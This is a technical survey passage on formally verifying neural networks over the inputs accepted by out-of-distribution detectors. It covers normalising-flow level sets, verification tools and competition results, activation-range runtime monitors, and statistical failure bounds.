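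*Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow and Gupta, 2019) uses one generator per digit. It defines a classifier as (ε, δ)-robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ over a random generator input z, every vector within ε of z produces an image that the classifier labels correctly. Checking this for a single z is an ordinary verification problem, but it took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes on a medium-sized network. A good estimate needs tens of thousands of vectors, which Fijalkow and Gupta considered out of reach, so they instead estimated how often a random generated image gets the right label. Eight classifiers that scored above 99% on the MNIST test set scored between 92.8% and 97.7% on digits from a generator trained on rotated, sheared and shifted images. Bad images may explain some of the errors. When five people looked at 100 digits from one generator, 4 were unrecognisable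 or misidentified. Even the full robustness check would have given an estimated probability, not a proof over a region of vectors.

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, set out to prove claims over entire regions. Their generator has two inputs with a physical meaning, a vehicle's distance d from a lane marking and its angle θ to the marking. They trained it on 10,000 images from a driving simulator, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels in black and white. A second network N estimates the distance from such an image. They divided the range of distances and angles into a 20 by 20 grid, and for each cell B a program called dReal tried to prove that

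|N(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 for every (d, θ) in B.

The program splits the cell into smaller and smaller boxes until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or reaches the limit of its precision without an answer. A counterexample consists of a distance and an angle, so an engineer can see in what situation the network fails without interpreting an image. The search is also much easier because it takes place in two dimensions instead of 256.

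These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, and a detector accepts far more. A generator G with two inputs produces at most a two-dimensional surface of images in the 256-dimensional space of pixel values. That surface has no volume, whereas the region a density detector accepts does, so almost none of the accepted images are outputs of G. If a camera image differs from every generated image by even one pixel, the proof doesn't apply to it, though a detector may accept it. The proofs don't strictly cover even the training images. When Serrano and colleagues compared these with the generator's reconstructions, the structural similarity was 0.823, where 1 means identical.

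To reach every accepted image, a generator needs as many inputs as an image has pixel values. It must also be invertible, so that each image corresponds to exactly one z and has a density that the detector can compute. A normalising flow meets both requirements.

### From a density threshold to linear constraints

A flow g turns an input x into a noise vector g(x), and its inverse turns noise vectors back into inputs. The log-density of x is the log-density of g(x) plus the log-determinant of the flow's Jacobian. In most flows the log-determinant varies from input to input, so a simple set of noise vectors does not correspond to a density level set. Abu Zaid and colleagues build their flow, VeriFlow, only from layers that keep the log-determinant constant.

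One such layer is an additive coupling layer, which is a coupling layer without the scaling factor. It keeps a and replaces b with b + t(a), where t is a ReLU network, so its determinant is 1 whatever t computes. The layer is piecewise affine because t is, and its inverse subtracts t(a). The other main component is an invertible affine map, which mixes the coordinates so that later coupling layers can change all of them. Its matrix is a product LU of triangular matrices, where L has ones on its diagonal and U has nonzero diagonal entries. The map is therefore invertible, and its determinant is the product of U's diagonal entries, which is the same for every input.

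For the noise, Abu Zaid and colleagues use a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian. Its density in d dimensions is

p_Z(z) = 2^(−d) · exp(−‖z‖₁), with ‖z‖₁ = |z₁| + … + |z_d|.

Write c for the constant log-determinant. Then

log p_X(x) = c − d · log 2 − ‖g(x)‖₁,

so the density of x is at least t exactly when ‖g(x)‖₁ ≤ r, with r = c − d · log 2 − log t. The accepted region is therefore

A = {x : ‖g(x)‖₁ ≤ r} = {F(z) : ‖z‖₁ ≤ r}.

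The set of noise vectors with ‖z‖₁ ≤ r is an ℓ₁ ball, which is a square standing on one corner in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. It has flat sides, so linear inequalities describe it exactly. Listing one inequality for every side would take 2^d of them, but with a helper variable u_i for each coordinate the conditions

−u_i ≤ z_i ≤ u_i for every i, and u₁ + … + u_d ≤ r

are enough. For 100 dimensions that makes 201 inequalities. With Gaussian noise the set would be a round ball, which needs a quadratic condition that many verification programs can't handle.

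The claim "for every x in A, property P holds of f(x)" becomes "for every z with ‖z‖₁ ≤ r, property P holds of f(F(z))". F is a piecewise-affine network, so a program can treat F followed by f as a single network. Every accepted input x equals F(g(x)), so checking every such z covers all of A and no other inputs.

For example, in two dimensions with r = 1, the ball is a square. Let F keep a and replace b with b + 3 · ReLU(a). F leaves the left half of the square in place and moves the corner at (1, 0) up to (1, 3). The accepted region then has corners at (−1, 0), (0, −1), (1, 3) and (0, 1). The dent at (0, 1) makes it non-convex, but its area is still 2.

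### What a constant determinant rules out

A is a single connected piece at every threshold. Any two accepted inputs come from noise vectors in the ball, and the straight line between those vectors stays inside the ball because the ball is convex. The flow F is continuous, so it maps that line to a continuous path through A that joins the two inputs.

This is a poor match for data with separate clusters, such as the sensor with two normal modes. In one dimension, an invertible piecewise-affine map whose slope has constant size is a straight line, so the fitted density has a single Laplace peak. An accepted region that contains both modes must therefore also contain every value between them. In higher dimensions, the flow can narrow the connection between clusters, but some inputs between them are always accepted. Training a separate flow for each digit, as Abu Zaid and colleagues do, reduces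 the problem. A detector could then accept an image if any of the ten flows accepts it, and the developer would need one proof per flow. But people write a 7 both with and without a crossbar, and the region accepted by the flow for sevens must still connect the two forms.

A constant determinant also fixes how volume grows with probability. F multiplies every volume by the same factor, so the ratio between the volumes of the 95% and 50% level sets depends only on the noise distribution, and training can't change it. The 2026 version of *VeriFlow*, by Abu Zaid and colleagues, loosens this restriction by also learning the distribution of ‖z‖₁ from the data. It cites a 2024 proof by Draxler and others that flows with a constant determinant can't approximate every distribution without this freedom. If the resulting density doesn't fall steadily as ‖z‖₁ grows, a level set can be a shell or several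 nested shells instead of a ball. Linear conditions still describe such a set, but it isn't convex, and nested shells are disconnected from each other.

Some loss of fit remains. On CIFAR-10, Abu Zaid and colleagues report an average log-density of about 4,500 for pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, compared with about 4,216 for a similar earlier flow (higher is better). If these figures are in nats, the better one equals 5.9 bits per dimension, a measure on which lower is better. The Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues reached 3.46 on new CIFAR-10 images. Part of the gap is probably due to model size, since Abu Zaid and colleagues trained their flows on a laptop.

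### Constraint solving and abstract interpretation

Two kinds of program can attempt the proof. The first is a constraint solver such as Marabou, which combines the inequalities for z, the equations of the flow and the classifier, and the negation of P into one system of conditions. Each ReLU with input s and output y adds a choice, either s ≥ 0 and y = s, or s ≤ 0 and y = 0. The solver tries combinations of choices and discards those that lead to a contradiction. If it finds a z that satisfies all the conditions, F(z) is an accepted input that violates P. If it rules out every combination, P holds on all of A. Given enough time, the solver always reaches a definite answer, but the problem is NP-complete, and proving a true property takes longer because the solver can't stop early at a counterexample.

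Abstract interpretation pushes an entire set through the network, layer by layer, and enlarges it where necessary to keep its shape simple. The program ERAN can use zonotopes, which are sets of the form

v₀ + e₁v₁ + … + e_k v_k, with every e_i between −1 and 1.

An affine layer turns one zonotope into another without error. The shared numbers e_i also preserve dependencies that interval bounds lose. If two units both equal 1 + e₁, their difference is exactly 0. An error appears only at a ReLU whose input s can have either sign. If s lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the program replaces the output with

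λs + μ + μ·e_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λl/2.

For l = −1 and u = 3, this bounds the output between 0.75s and 0.75s + 0.75. The true output always lies within these bounds, so the final zonotope contains every output the network can produce. If the whole zonotope satisfies P, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the outputs that violate P may be ones that the program added.

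With VeriFlow, approximation errors start in the flow, because the zonotope that comes out of F is an outer approximation of A. More errors then build up in the classifier. Abu Zaid and colleagues expected that keeping the approximation tight would be a major challenge.

### What the experiments verified

The 2024 experiments used the shrunken MNIST digits, with 100 pixels and therefore 100 noise coordinates. Each digit had its own flow with three coupling layers, and the classifiers were about 90% accurate. One search looked for 7s and 8s that the classifier was unconfident about. When it covered only the 1% level set, which holds 1% of the probability, the counterexamples looked like 7s and 8s. These are more useful to a developer than counterexamples that look like noise, because they show real weaknesses of the classifier.

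Abu Zaid and colleagues measured running times on a property that holds, namely that the classifier labels everything from the flow for zeros as a 0. ERAN's zonotope method cannot start from an ℓ₁ ball, because an ℓ₁ ball is not a zonotope. Every face of a zonotope looks the same after a half-turn around its centre, but in three dimensions the ℓ₁ ball is an octahedron, whose faces are triangles. The researchers therefore verified only part of the 1% level set. A noise distribution whose level sets are cubes would avoid the problem, since a cube is a zonotope, but it caused fitting difficulties in early trials.

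On this smaller set, both programs finished within seconds for classifiers of up to 15 layers, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the depth. Marabou was up to 70 times slower than ERAN. The gap grew much wider on larger input sets, and Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a set that ERAN verified in 20 milliseconds. The researchers suspect that Marabou does well on small sets because it starts with its own round of abstract interpretation, which can settle most of the ReLUs before the search begins, and that this stops working on large sets.

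The 2026 version moves to full-size digits with 784 pixels and verifies a stronger property. For every z in the level set and every image x′ within ε of F(z), the classifier must give x′ the same label as F(z). This covers a layer of images around A as well as A itself. For a flow trained on zeros, a two-layer classifier and ε = 0.001, Marabou finished the proof in 3.7 seconds. Checking images one at a time took longer than this beyond about 170 images with Marabou, or about 160 with α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting on ReLUs. But Marabou behaved erratically when given several networks at once, so Abu Zaid and colleagues replaced the level set with a small box that contains less than 1% of it. They acknowledge that this may make the running times optimistic.

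Even the largest box that fits inside an ℓ₁ ball can fill far less than 1% of it. A box that extends a_i from the centre in coordinate i fits inside a ball of radius r only if a₁ + … + a_d ≤ r. Its volume is largest when every a_i equals r/d, and it then fills d!/d^d of the ball. That fraction is about 10^−42 in 100 dimensions and about 2 × 10^−339 in 784 dimensions.

### How large is the 1% level set?

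The 1% level set contains the inputs with the highest density, but a detector that accepted only this set would reject 99% of normal inputs. A usable detector needs to accept something like the 95% level set.

For a Laplace base in 100 dimensions, each |z_i| has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so their sum, ‖z‖₁, follows a gamma distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The quantiles of this distribution give the radius r of the ball that contains each share of the probability. The volume of the ball is proportional to r^100. Because the flow multiplies all volumes by the same factor, the ratios in the last column hold for the accepted images as well as for the noise vectors.

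| Normal inputs accepted | Radius r | Volume relative to the 1% set |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78 | 1 |
| 50% | 100 | 3 × 10^10 |
| 95% | 117 | 3 × 10^17 |
| 99% | 125 | 2 × 10^20 |

A proof over the 1% level set therefore covers only about one part in 3 × 10^17 of the region that a detector would accept. It also leaves out nearly all the normal data, because most samples have a norm between 80 and 120.

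The gap is even wider for a box inside the 1% set. The largest such box extends only 0.78 from the centre in each coordinate. A Laplace sample falls inside it with probability (1 − e^(−0.78))^100, or about 3 × 10^−27, so in practice no test image would. In the 95% ball, a single coordinate can reach 117, about 150 times as far.

Running time depends more on how many ReLUs can be both on and off within the set than on the set's volume, since a proof can cover a very large set in one step. In a small box near the centre, most ReLUs probably stay on or stay off throughout, which would make the proof easy. Over the 95% ball, many more could switch, so both the search and the approximation errors would grow. Marabou's timeouts on larger sets are consistent with this, but the published running times don't show how either program would perform on the full ball.

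### What verification programs could handle in 2026

The Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares programs each year on shared problems and hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182.

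The proportion is high partly because people propose problems that programs have some chance of solving within minutes. The input set sizes are more informative. The last row of the table shows the VeriFlow problem for comparison.

| Problem | Inputs that vary | Input set |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | Ranges of flight measurements |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | All states within fixed limits |
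| Image generator joined to a distance estimator | 5 | Small ranges of distance and noise |
| Stability of a drone controller | 6 | Ring between two values of a learned function |
| Sentence classification | 30 | Smallest box around rewordings of a sentence |
| CIFAR-10 with a small vision transformer | 3,072 | Changes of at most 1/255 per value |
| 95% level set of a flow on 10 by 10 digits | 100 | ℓ₁ ball of radius 117 |

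In the competition problems, either a few inputs vary widely or many inputs vary slightly. In a flow's level set, many inputs vary widely. The standard problem set now includes generative specifications, but their generators have few inputs. The distance-estimator problem has one input for the distance to a vehicle and four for the surroundings. Another problem, in which an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera, has two inputs for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the environment.

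The drone problem is the closest in form to a density threshold. Its input set contains all states x with c₁ < V(x) < c₂, where V is a learned function, much as A contains all inputs whose score passes t. But the drone problem has only 6 dimensions, and none of the problems that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a density's level set as its input set.

Verification can be hard on small input sets too. The competition included six image classifiers that their developer had trained specifically to make robustness proofs easier. α,β-CROWN ran on 60,000 robustness problems for these networks, each concerning small changes to one image, and failed to finish 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds. For one network, it failed to finish 14% of the problems.

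The old file format for verification problems could describe only one network at a time, so Abu Zaid and colleagues had to merge the flow and the classifier by hand. The format introduced in 2026 allows several networks and linear relations between variables, and most of the competing programs could read most problems written in it. A developer can now state the VeriFlow problem without merging the networks first, though a program may still fail to solve it.

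### The conditions of the proof

A proof of P for every z with ‖z‖₁ ≤ r protects a deployed system only if the system computes ‖g(x)‖₁ for each input with the same flow and runs the classifier only when the result is at most r. A different detector, such as one that uses nearest neighbours, may accept inputs outside A, which the proof doesn't cover. The check takes little compute, because inverting an additive coupling layer takes no more work than applying it. If the developer retrains the flow or raises r to reduce false rejections, the old proof no longer applies. Lowering r is safe, because the new region lies inside the old one.

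With this check in place, the claim holds however badly the flow fits the data, but a bad fit makes the detector less useful. The detector rejects normal inputs if the flow gives them low density. If the flow gives high density to meaningless inputs, A contains them, and P may fail there or make no sense. A may also contain vectors with pixel values outside the allowed range, because the flow doesn't prevent this. The developer can exclude them by adding the limits on F(z) to the problem as further linear constraints. Without the check, the proof applies to the inputs that the system will receive only if the flow fits the data well.

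Abu Zaid and colleagues test the fit in two parts. They first compare the distribution of ‖g(x)‖₁ for real images with the distribution the model assumes. For images of zeros, the two cumulative distributions differed by at most 0.0375, so at any radius r the share of real zeros inside the ball was within 3.75 percentage points of the intended share. Larger errors are easy to correct by choosing r from held-out images, as with any other detector.

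They then test whether the noise vectors of real images point in all directions equally, as the model assumes, and find that they don't. Each coordinate should be positive half the time, but only about half of the 784 coordinates passed a test of this, and a test on the relative sizes of the coordinates rejected the model with a p-value of practically zero. Real digits therefore occupy only some parts of the ball, and the rest probably corresponds to OOD images, which the detector would accept. Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the learned level sets contain the true ones and also some OOD inputs. The claim about OOD inputs is well supported, but the tests don't show that the learned sets contain the true ones, because two regions can both hold 95% of normal images even if each leaves out images that the other includes.

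The arithmetic of the deployed machine must also match the model in the proof. Many verification programs reason about exact real numbers, while a deployed network uses floating-point numbers and rounds after each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 gives 0, because the format can't represent 10^8 + 1, but (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 gives 1. The same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs on two machines that add numbers in different orders. Cordeiro and colleagues point out another gap, which is that programs verify a copy of the network in a standard exchange format whose documentation doesn't define some operations exactly.

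VNN-COMP faced this problem when judging counterexamples. In 2026 the organisers ran each counterexample through a fixed version of the same software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10^−4, the program that found it still earned its points, but the result didn't count as evidence against another program that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still change with the details of the computation.

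A developer can allow for rounding by proving slightly more than necessary. Suppose rounding changes the computed value of ‖g(x)‖₁ by at most η and each output of the classifier by at most κ. Every input that the machine accepts then has a true norm of at most r + η. If the program proves on this larger ball that the exact outputs satisfy P with a margin of κ, the rounded outputs satisfy P too. With r = 117 and η = 0.01 in 100 dimensions, the ball grows by less than 1% in volume, so the proof should need little extra computation. Finding values of η and κ that are certain to hold for the machine in question is harder.

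Verification programs can also contain bugs. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed program and one from the winner as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample. Two sets of problems, with either known answers or deliberately hidden counterexamples, exist mainly to expose such bugs. In the longer term, the organisers want to require programs to output proofs that a simpler program can check.

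## Can the monitor be chosen so that the proof becomes easy?

VeriFlow's proof starts from a noise vector with as many coordinates as the input and has to pass through the flow and the whole network. A developer can avoid most of this work by starting the proof at a late layer. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, 2019) did this for an Audi network that reads camera images and computes a car's next waypoint and orientation. As in the VeriFlow experiments, verification over all possible images produced only meaningless counterexamples, such as images without texture.

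They instead ran the network on its training images and recorded the smallest and largest values of each unit in a layer close to the output. These ranges form a box. A verification program then tries to prove that the remaining layers give a safe output for every set of activations in the box. A runtime monitor (a check that runs on each input) raises an alarm if any activation leaves its range. If a unit's training values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, a value of 0.7 raises the alarm. This method is called assume-guarantee verification, because the proof assumes that the activations lie in the box and the monitor checks that assumption.

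### Why the preimage does not matter

Write the network as f(x) = q(h(x)), where the feature map h runs up to the monitored layer and q is the rest. With B for the box, the program proves that

for every a in B, property P holds of q(a).

If the monitor accepts x, then h(x) is in B, so P holds for q(h(x)), which is f(x). This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the accepted region, which is the preimage of B under h. A single proof on the features covers all 1,024 intervals in the folding example, and the endless strip is no harder. The program only has to analyze q, even if the feature map contains millions of units.

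As with any over-approximation, the proof can fail because of points that don't matter, in this case activations in B that no input produces.

Without the monitor, a developer could use abstract interpretation to compute a set that contains every activation the network can produce. That set is usually much larger than the box of activation ranges recorded on the training data, so P is more likely to fail somewhere in it. The smaller box makes the proof easier, but the proof then protects the system only while the monitor is running. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) add a small margin to both ends of each range. This reduces false alarms but enlarges the set the proof has to cover.

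### Adding one more bound

Suppose the monitored layer has two units, with training ranges of 0 to 2 for a₁ and 1 to 3 for a₂, and the output is a₁ − a₂. Over the box formed by these ranges, the output is largest at the corner (2, 1), where it equals 1. If the safety limit is 0.5, the proof therefore fails.

But perhaps no training input combined a high a₁ with a low a₂. If the largest difference in the training data was 0.3, the developer can add the condition a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0.3 to the monitor. The output is then at most 0.3 for every accepted input, and the proof succeeds. The new condition removes only a small triangle, about 6% of the box's area.

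Cheng and colleagues found that plain boxes were often too coarse for the Audi network, so in some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring units. Using ranges recorded on one stretch of a German motorway, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such a road, and they suspect that the main cause is the network itself.

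Recording every pairwise difference requires much more computation as layers get wider. A layer of 512 units has 511 neighbouring pairs but 130,816 pairs in total. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, compared boxes with octagons, which add diagonal constraints for every pair of units. On MNIST, octagons in one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes in four layers took 2 seconds, detected more unfamiliar digits and raised fewer false alarms.

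In the two-unit example, the added condition is a limit on the output, so the system could have enforced it without a proof by discarding any output above 0.5. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, give two reasons to want a proof as well. A runtime check that replaces unsafe actions (a shield) may take too long to find a safe alternative, and the alternative may be a poor choice for the robot's task. A proof shows before deployment where the system will not need the shield.

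### What an ellipsoid costs

A Gaussian fitted to the activations, as in the Mahalanobis detector, gives an ellipsoid instead of a box:

(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) ≤ r².

Suppose that the rest of the network is linear, with output c · a for a vector of weights c. Substituting a = μ + Σ^(1/2)w turns the ellipsoid into the ball ‖w‖ ≤ r and the output into c · μ + (Σ^(1/2)c) · w. The output is largest when w has length r and points in the same direction as Σ^(1/2)c, so

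maximum of c · a = c · μ + r√(cᵀΣc).

The square root is the standard deviation of the output under the fitted Gaussian. The output is therefore at most r standard deviations above its mean everywhere in the ellipsoid. The proof takes one line of arithmetic. With several classes, the developer repeats the calculation for each ellipsoid.

The formula also accounts for correlations. In the two-unit example, let the means be 1 and 2, both standard deviations 0.5, and r = 2.45, which accepts 95% of Gaussian data with two features. If the units are independent, the output a₁ − a₂ has a standard deviation of 0.71 and a maximum of 0.73, so the proof fails for a limit of 0.5. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.22 and the maximum is −0.45, so the proof succeeds.

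With 512 features, accepting 95% of Gaussian data requires r to be about 23.8. The proof then allows the output to be 23.8 standard deviations above its mean, although 95% of random draws stay below 1.64 standard deviations. The probability that a random draw exceeds 23.8 is about 10^−125.

This gap arises because a random draw spreads its deviation over 512 directions. It lies about √512 ≈ 22.6 standard deviations from the mean overall, but typically only about one in any single direction. The ellipsoid also contains a point that lies 23.8 standard deviations out in the direction that matters to the output and at the mean in all others. The monitor would accept that point, so the proof has to cover it. An OOD or deliberately altered input might produce such activations even though normal data never would.

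The developer can lower the proven bound from 23.8 to 4 by choosing a monitor that also rejects inputs for which c · a is more than 4 standard deviations above its mean. Only about 0.003% of Gaussian data fail this extra test. Real activations may not be Gaussian, so Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at most 6.25% fail, whatever the distribution. The bound of 4 holds in either case because it depends only on what the monitor accepts.

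The same method helps when q contains ReLUs. Each unit in the next layer starts from a weighted sum of the activations, so the formula gives exact limits on that sum. Suppose the sum's mean is 5 standard deviations above zero. If the limits are 23.8 standard deviations on either side of the mean, the unit may be on or off and the program has to consider both cases, but if they are 4, the unit is always on and the program can treat it as linear. Limiting 1,000 such sums to 4 standard deviations on either side rejects at most 6.3% of Gaussian data.

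Whether a box or an ellipsoid gives the better bound depends on the output weights. For 512 independent Gaussian features, a box that accepts 95% of the data extends 3.89 standard deviations from the mean along each feature, while an ellipsoid that accepts 95% extends 23.8 standard deviations in every direction. The box therefore gives a much tighter bound if the output depends on a single feature. But if k features matter equally, the farthest corner of the box in those features is 3.89√k standard deviations from the mean. The ellipsoid is better once k exceeds 37, and at k = 512 the box allows 88 standard deviations.

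### False alarms and missed inputs

Tight ranges make proofs easier but reject more normal inputs. If a unit has taken n different values in training, a new normal value falls outside their range with probability 2/(n + 1), because it is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values. With 50,000 training images and 512 independent units, a single box would reject about 2% of new normal images. A box fitted to one class of 5,000 images would reject 19% of new images from that class, and a box fitted to a cluster of 70 images would reject practically everything. Real units depend on each other, which usually lowers these rates, but ranges fitted to small clusters still need some tolerance.

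An on-off monitor records which units in a layer are active, but not how strongly. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) stored, for each class, the patterns produced by training images that the network classified correctly. Their monitor raised an alarm when a new pattern differed from all of them in more than a chosen number of units. The table shows their results for a layer of 40 units on new MNIST digits. The last column is calculated using the network's 1.19% error rate on these digits.

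| Units allowed to differ | Images that raise an alarm | Share of alarms that are real errors | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

More tolerance makes each alarm more informative, but the monitor then misses most errors. For stop signs in a German traffic-sign collection, allowing three units to differ reduced alarms from 33% of images to 4.6%. These tests measured errors on normal images, so they don't show how well the monitor detects OOD inputs.

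On-off patterns alone are also a poor basis for a proof. A unit that is on can have any positive value, so in the two-unit example a₁ − a₂ could be arbitrarily large. The developer would have to add ranges for the units' values to limit it.

Henzinger and colleagues group each class's training activations into clusters and fit a box to each cluster. Their monitor accepts an input only if its activations lie in one of the predicted class's boxes. On MNIST, with five digits known and five unknown, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms.

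Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, calculates the margin instead. For each training input, a program bounds the activations that could result from changing the input (or an earlier layer's activations) by up to a chosen amount, and the monitor accepts that entire range. Inputs within the chosen distance of a training example then provably never raise an alarm. On a laboratory race track, this cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of inputs, while the monitor detected dark conditions, a construction site and ice about as often as before. At ten pictures a second, this would mean one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Cheng also found that some monitors raised no false alarms but rarely raised correct ones.

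In 2026, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* turned clustered boxes into a graded score by counting how many monitored values fall outside the nearest box. A variant averages this count over all classes, weighted by the network's class probabilities. The method uses about √n boxes for a class with n training images, or about 70 per class on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of normal images falsely flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of OOD images.

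| Detector | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, far | ImageNet, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 32% | 50% | 63% | 85% |
| Nearest neighbours | 24% | 34% | 34% | 71% |
| Boxes, predicted class | 20% | 34% | 35% | 72% |
| Boxes, averaged over classes | 20% | 34% | 22% | 66% |

Clustered boxes are therefore at least competitive with the usual density scores, and the averaged version is clearly better on ImageNet. But all four detectors would reject a large share of normal images if they were set to catch nearly all OOD images.

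The changes that improve detection also make the monitor less useful for proofs. A threshold that allows five values outside the box doesn't limit how far outside they can be. The method also divides the last hidden layer's activations by their overall length, so it sets no limit on their size. Another version of the score adds up how far the values lie outside the box. Without the division by length, a threshold on that sum would give a bounded set that linear inequalities can describe, and a verification program could work with it.

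No monitor detects every kind of OOD input well. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 monitors on an MNIST network. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 1.00 on digits with inverted colours but only 0.49 on digits with increased contrast.

### What the proof leaves open

An unfamiliar input passes the monitor if its activations look ordinary. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running another detector in parallel. The proof still holds for such an input, so the Audi network would not output a command to steer far left if its late activations indicated a right-hand bend. But an image of static has no correct steering command, so the proof doesn't help in that case.

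The property must also be expressible in terms of the monitored layer and the output. "The road bends right" is a fact about the image, so Cheng and colleagues train a small extra network to recognise right-hand bends from the monitored activations. The program then checks only the activations that this network classifies as right-hand bends. If 30% of images show a right-hand bend and the extra network misses one in ten of them, the proof leaves out 3% of all images. That figure applies only to normal images, and the rate of such mistakes on accepted OOD inputs is unknown.

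Sometimes the late layer doesn't contain the necessary information. When Cheng and colleagues tried to recognise vehicles in adjacent lanes, the extra network did little better than chance. They suggest that the main network had discarded this information because it was irrelevant to the waypoint. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues for monitoring meaningful states of the system instead of opaque activations, and adds that a monitor is valid only if the representation it reads is correct.

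Corsi and colleagues design their robot controller so that its safety properties concern physical measurements. A large model interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives safety measurements, such as distances from a laser scanner, and chooses the action. A tanh function keeps each of the large model's numbers between −1 and 1, and verification covers every combination of values in that range. The system therefore doesn't need to monitor these numbers, and the verification result holds however badly the large model misreads an image.

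Corsi and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, one of them with two different large models. The verification program certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the small network's input space. The guarantee is statistical, with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. A shield checks actions in the rest of the space, and the combined system had no safety violations in simulation. It also had no collisions in 18 runs on a physical robot, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without the shield, though 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true rate of up to 15%. The method doesn't cover requirements that the safety sensors can't measure, such as not placing a glass near the edge of a table.

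### When actions determine the next input

Unlike an image classifier, a controller influences its next input, as when a car's steering changes what its camera sees. It can therefore take a sequence of actions that each look normal and still end up outside the accepted region. An alarm at that point helps only if a safe response is still available.

One option is to verify a small region repeatedly during operation. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) uses a neural certificate, a function that guarantees safety wherever it satisfies certain conditions. The monitor computes a set containing every state the system could soon reach and checks the conditions there. If the conditions fail, the monitor issues a warning and can trigger a fail-safe response. The paper demonstrates this on a simulated satellite rendezvous.

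*Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) proposes a way to avoid leaving the region. A density threshold isn't enough if the controller applies it one step at a time, because the current state and action may have high density even though every possible continuation leads to unfamiliar states. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, illustrates this weakness with a drone that flies straight because there is no obstacle immediately ahead, and then can't turn in time to miss a tree.

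Let p(s, u) be the density of taking action u in state s in the training data, and let s′ be the state that follows. A Lyapunov density model G starts as −log p(s, u), and a program repeatedly replaces it with

max{ −log p(s, u), the smallest G(s′, u′) over all next actions u′ }.

Each update looks one step further ahead. Once the values stop changing, G(s, u) is the negative log of the highest density level that the system can maintain, starting with action u in state s. The controller may take an action only if G(s, u) ≤ −log c, where c is the lowest acceptable density.

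Suppose a vehicle can turn left or right. Turning left is common in the training data but leads to a narrow road that ends somewhere the data hardly cover. Turning right is less common but leads to a loop the vehicle can follow indefinitely.

| State and action | Density | −log p | Final G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| Continue along the narrow road | 0.4 | 0.92 | 4.61 |
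| Remain at the end of the road | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Turn right and follow the loop | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

With c = 0.1, the limit is 2.30. The ordinary density allows the left turn, and two steps later the vehicle has no acceptable action. The Lyapunov density model rules out the left turn from the start. Its accepted region is the part of the density's accepted region where the system can remain. A controller that stayed inside this smaller region would keep satisfying the assumption of a proof over it.

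This guarantee requires the true density and exact knowledge of how the system responds to actions. In practice a developer learns G from data, and the learned function can be wrong on unfamiliar states. Kang reports that a weaker guarantee still holds, depending on the size of the learning errors. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and glucose control, learned models performed better than single-step densities on several tasks. But the hopping robot fell over when c was too low and stood still when c was too high.

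The formula also assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Fog or a pedestrian stepping into the road can take a car outside the region no matter what the controller does, so the system still needs a monitor and a safe response to its alarms.

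## When proof is out of reach, can the chance of failure on accepted inputs be bounded?

A proof over the accepted region A shows that no accepted input violates the property P. For most large networks, no verification program can finish such a proof, so the developer can only make the weaker claim that accepted inputs rarely violate P. Whether that claim is true depends on where the inputs come from. If P fails only on a tiny patch of A, the failure rate might be one in a billion for ordinary inputs but 100% for inputs chosen by someone who has found the patch.

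### A million tests without a failure

Write F for the set of accepted inputs on which P fails, and r for the probability that a random test input falls in F. The probability that n independent test inputs all avoid F is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ e^(−rn).

If r were greater than 3/n, this probability would be less than e^(−3), or about 5%. A developer who sees no failures in n tests can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that r is at most about 3/n. For n = 1,000,000, that is three in a million. Raising the confidence to 99.9% only raises the bound to 6.9/n, but lowering the bound to one in a billion takes 3 billion tests, even at 95% confidence.

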